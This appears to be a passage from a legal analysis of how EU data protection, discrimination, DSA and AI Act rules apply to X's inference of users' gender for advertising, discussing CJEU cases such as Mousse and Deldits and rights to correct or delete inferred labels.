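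The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since made X's position more difficult. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), it ruled that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, so their rights outweighed Facebook's interest in doing so. The case centred on data that Facebook gathered from other websites and apps and combined with users' accounts. X also uses cookies and data from advertising partners, so the reasoning seems to apply to it too, although the Court was not considering gender labels.

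A later judgment, *Mousse* (C-394/23, January 2025), did concern gender. The French railway company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. Mousse, a French association, complained to the national data protection authority that the company did not need this information. The authority rejected the complaint in 2021, Mousse went to court, and France's Council of State asked the CJEU to interpret the GDPR.

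The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), explains that the company could not justify requiring customers' titles as necessary for its contract with them. It wanted the titles in order to personalise its messages, but it could carry passengers without doing that, and it could use a gender-neutral greeting.

On legitimate interests, the CJEU listed three situations in which using the titles would not count as necessary:

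- The company did not tell customers what its legitimate interest was when it collected the data.
- It used the data more than was strictly necessary for that interest.
- The customers' rights could outweigh the interest, in particular because of a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity.

Any one of these is enough to defeat the company's case. The judgment left the French court to apply them to the facts.

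*Mousse* applies only partly to X. SNCF Connect forced customers to answer, while X lets users leave the field blank and then guesses their gender. X's approach demands less of users but is also less open, because a customer who ticks "Madame" at least knows that the company has the information. X can answer an objection about openness, since its privacy documents disclose that it infers gender, even if few people read them.

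The second point is worse for X. If a railway must consider a neutral greeting before it asks for a title, a platform should have to consider targeting by interest before it guesses a gender. But targeting is more central to X's business than greetings are to a railway's, and X may be able to show that knowing gender improves targeting. Evidence on how much worse its advertising would perform without the guess would help settle this.

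The 2023 results have their clearest legal use on the third point. The Court named discrimination on grounds of gender identity as a risk that can tip the balance, and X's error rate is far higher for people outside the binary than for everyone else. These unequal errors are evidence of such a risk, though they do not by themselves amount to discrimination.

### Discrimination without special protection

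Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Gender is not on the list, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out, although it is one of the most widely recognised grounds of discrimination. A company may use special category data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. If the list included gender, X could no longer rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, as it does now.

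Discrimination law fills only part of the gap. Someone normally breaks it only by making a listed kind of decision, such as whether to hire people or offer them services, in a way that disadvantages people with a listed characteristic.

Suppose an employer advertises an engineering job on X and shows the advertisement only to users labelled male. This is direct discrimination, since it treats women less favourably because of their gender. If the employer instead targets followers of certain football and car accounts because its current engineers follow them, far fewer women may see the job. That may be indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. If the employer chose those accounts to keep women out, it is using the profile to hide deliberate discrimination, which Custers called masking in earlier work on profiling.

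Correct labels can exclude women too. When the employer targets men, a woman whom X has correctly labelled female misses the advertisement, while a woman wrongly labelled male sees it. More accurate guesses would therefore exclude more women.

To prove discrimination, a user would therefore need evidence of what happened after the guess, and the two surveys contain none. Someone must have used the label, or a substitute for it, to decide who saw an offer of a kind that the law covers. The people left out must have been worse off than others in a comparable position, without a valid justification. It may also be unclear whether the advertiser or X is responsible.

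Many gendered advertisements would fall outside the law even with such evidence. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services excludes "the content of media and advertising". Lawyers could argue about whether choosing an audience counts as content, but a make-up advertisement shown only to women is a much weaker discrimination case than a job advertisement shown only to men.

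In 2021 the researchers wrote that misgendering was not serious enough to count as harassment under "certain specific legal provisions". Their source is an essay on Canada's Bill C-16, which is of little use for interpreting European law.

Deleting the labels would not solve the problem either. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that a program without gender data can still find patterns that stand in for it, like the football accounts in the example. They favour using gender data during development to design systems that do not produce discriminatory patterns. If X stopped recording gender, it would also become harder to check whether women and men see the same jobs.

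### Seeing and correcting the label

The GDPR gives people the right to see data about themselves and to have inaccurate data corrected. But users have to disclose more about themselves to correct a guess, which the researchers called a privacy paradox.

When a woman labelled male corrects the label, she turns an uncertain guess into a confirmed fact. A non-binary person who corrects theirs may have to disclose something they have told very few people.

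The rights apply only to personal data. In 2025 the group wrote that it was unclear whether this includes inferred data, which an organisation derives and the person did not supply. The group cited *Tell me something new* (2024), but there Custers and Vrabec write more confidently that inferences are usually personal data once an organisation ascribes them to an identifiable individual. X attaches its label to a user's account, so the label should qualify.

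Custers and Vrabec then asked whether each of the GDPR's rights covers inferred data. The table gives their answers for five of these rights.

| Right | Does it cover inferred data? | Use against a gender label |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Partly | See the label |
| Correction | No | Replace the label |
| Erasure | Yes | Have X delete the label |
| Portability | Probably not | Take the label to another platform |
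| Objection | Yes | Stop X from using the label |

The "no" for correction conflicts with an example in the same article, in which a company's database lists John as female, although he and everybody else regard him as male. Custers and Vrabec write that John can use his right to correction, and cite the 2021 Twitter article at this point.

Their reasons for the "no" mostly concern a different type of inference. If an insurer calculates that a woman has a 75% chance of developing cancer within five years, she can't show that the figure is wrong, even after the five years have passed. A company can also defend an inference as statistically sound even when it is wrong about a particular person. John's case is easier because the record concerns a present fact about him that he knows. A gender label on X is much closer to John's record than to the cancer forecast.

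Later that year, Häuselmann and Custers (2024) took a clearer position in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, arguing that the right to correction covers all personal data, including inferences. They reject the view that people can correct only the data that go into a calculation, which an adviser to the CJEU had implied in a case about credit scores.

This dispute matters for gender inference because the input is usually accurate even when X mislabels a woman. She did write those posts and follow those accounts, so a right to correct only the input would not let her correct the label.

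Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, are more pessimistic about current law. They call inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights over them, and argue that the Court has largely confined data protection law to the data that go into an inference. They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences. A company would have to explain in advance why its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether its methods are reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. X's guess might count as high-risk because it invades privacy, but not under their other main criterion, which covers inferences that are hard to verify and used for important decisions.

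Häuselmann and Custers see three obstacles to using the right to correction, even if it covers inferences. Nobody can verify a prediction about the future. A person who disputes an inference about a subjective state, such as an emotion, has only their own word as evidence, because no one else can confirm it. And people can't correct data they don't know about.

The first obstacle hardly affects gender labels. The third is smaller on X than elsewhere, because X shows users its guess if they find the right page. Häuselmann and Custers add that, according to the CJEU, a person who asks for a copy of their data is entitled to data that the company generated itself. A user who can't find the label in the mobile app could therefore request it. But the GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic behind the label only for automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and the choice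 of an advertisement will seldom have such effects.

Subjectivity seems to be the obstacle that best fits gender identity. Häuselmann and Custers conclude from several courts' rulings that a person must offer "objectively verifiable evidence" that the new data are correct. In their view, a person's own statement about an emotion does not meet this standard. If the same held for gender identity, people would be unable to prove their own, even though they know it best.

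A 2017 CJEU ruling about exam papers creates a further difficulty. The court decided that a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong answers after the exam, because the purpose of the data is to show what the candidate knew. Accuracy therefore depends on the purpose of the data. Häuselmann and Custers observe that targeted advertising only needs to be more accurate than untargeted advertising to attract companies. X's guesses easily reach that level, so X could argue that they are accurate enough even when they are wrong about an individual.

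This argument is weak once a user has complained. Tolerating errors across millions of accounts is different from keeping a known error in one of them, and correcting it takes X almost no effort. X also presents the label as the user's gender, not as an advertising score.

### What *Deldits* changed

*Deldits* (C-247/23) was still pending when Häuselmann and Custers wrote. The CJEU decided it in March 2025. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an Iranian refugee obtained protection in Hungary in 2014 because of his transgender identity. He had submitted medical certificates stating that he was born female and that his gender identity was male, but the asylum register recorded him as female.

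The Hungarian authority refused to change the entry without further evidence. As Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules on right of rectification of gender identity* explains, the Court ruled that an authority must correct a person's recorded gender identity if it is shown to be inaccurate. The authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of gender reassignment surgery.

The judgment makes the problem of subjectivity look less serious, because it treats gender identity as something a person can have corrected in a record and limits the proof an authority can demand. It does not establish that a person's own word is enough, since this refugee had medical certificates, and it concerns a public register rather than a company's guess. Still, a platform that wants a label for advertising has much less reason to demand evidence than a state that keeps an official register. X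 asks for no evidence and lets users overwrite the guess, so proof would become an issue only if X changed that policy.

Later cases show that *Deldits* has not settled the law even for public registers. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a claimant in Hungary who relied on the judgment to seek a change to her record. She argued that the register contained "sex", not "sex at birth", so her entry should match the female identity in which she lived. Both the first court and the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, rejected her claim.

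In March 2026 the CJEU ruled in favour of a Bulgarian woman who had moved to Italy and wanted her gender data changed. According to Agence Europe's *EU country must allow citizen who has exercised right to free movement*, the Court found that a member state breaks EU law if its rules prevent such a change for a national who has used the right to free movement. The ruling protects people against their own governments but would not help a user in a dispute with X.

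None of these cases resolves the paradox of disclosure, because a user must always give their actual gender to have the label corrected. They can instead ask X to delete the label, or object to its use for direct marketing, without revealing their gender. If the advertising on X counts as direct marketing, the GDPR obliges the company to stop using the data for it once the user objects, without weighing its interests against the user's. On paper, this is a better remedy for someone who never wanted X to know their gender.

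Even after X deletes a gender label, the label may come back. Custers and Vrabec warn that automated systems can infer deleted data again. They compare this to a town that deletes a record at a resident's request, but the nightly update from a central database restores it. To respect a deletion, X would have to keep a record not to guess that user's gender again.

### The newer rules

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, regulates how platforms use the guess more than the guess itself. Article 26 requires platforms to tell users the main parameters used to select the advertisements they see. It also bans advertising based on profiling with special category data. The ban uses the GDPR's list of special categories, which does not include gender, so X can still let advertisers target men or women.

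Article 27 covers recommender systems, which select and rank what users see. Platforms must state the main parameters of these systems and any options for changing them. If gender is an important factor in X's recommendations, X has to say so, but it does not have to explain how it worked out the gender. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues therefore go too far in reading Article 27 as a duty to disclose how gender inference operates.

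Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms, including X, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The gender label should not affect the feed of a user who chooses that version. X can still keep the label and use it for advertising. The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess risks such as discrimination, and this requirement might give regulators their best chance to ask who gets the wrong labels.

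The EU's AI Act offers most users even less help. In 2025 the researchers described algorithmic accuracy as a legal requirement under the Act, but the Act's detailed duties on accuracy and transparency apply to "high-risk" systems. They acknowledged this limit for the transparency rules in Article 13 and concluded that those rules do not help X's users.

Two parts of the high-risk list could still apply. One covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics. A system that guesses gender from profile pictures might fall under it, but one that relies on posts and followed accounts would not. The other covers systems intended for recruitment, including those that place targeted job advertisements. That comes close to the engineering example, although X could argue that it built its advertising tools for general use.

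### Opt-out, consent or a ban

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough. Learning that X has labelled them female does little for a non-binary user if the system has no better label to offer. The researchers want policymakers to reconsider whether gender inference should be legal in certain contexts, and mention three possible restrictions: an opt-out, a requirement of explicit consent, or a prohibition in specific contexts.

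An opt-out helps only people who know about the guess, and the right to object already provides something similar for marketing. If explicit consent were required, X could not guess the gender of users who ignored the question. This would also address the objection of the many respondents who had a correct label and still disliked the practice. A prohibition would protect people whether or not they had opted out or consented, but the researchers do not specify the contexts in which it would apply. Job advertising would be a sensible place to start, because exclusion there can deprive someone of an income.

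The researchers worry that platforms and lawmakers have little incentive to act because so few people get a wrong label. Their survey gives some reason for optimism, since over half of the respondents opposed the guess. The researchers see "growing hostility toward gender diversity" at X and think direct change there may be unlikely. They hope that documenting the problem will instead inform public debate, legal scrutiny and the design of other platforms. Legal scrutiny, at least, does not depend on X's goodwill, since Mousse obtained its ruling by complaining to a regulator and going to court when the regulator rejected the complaint.
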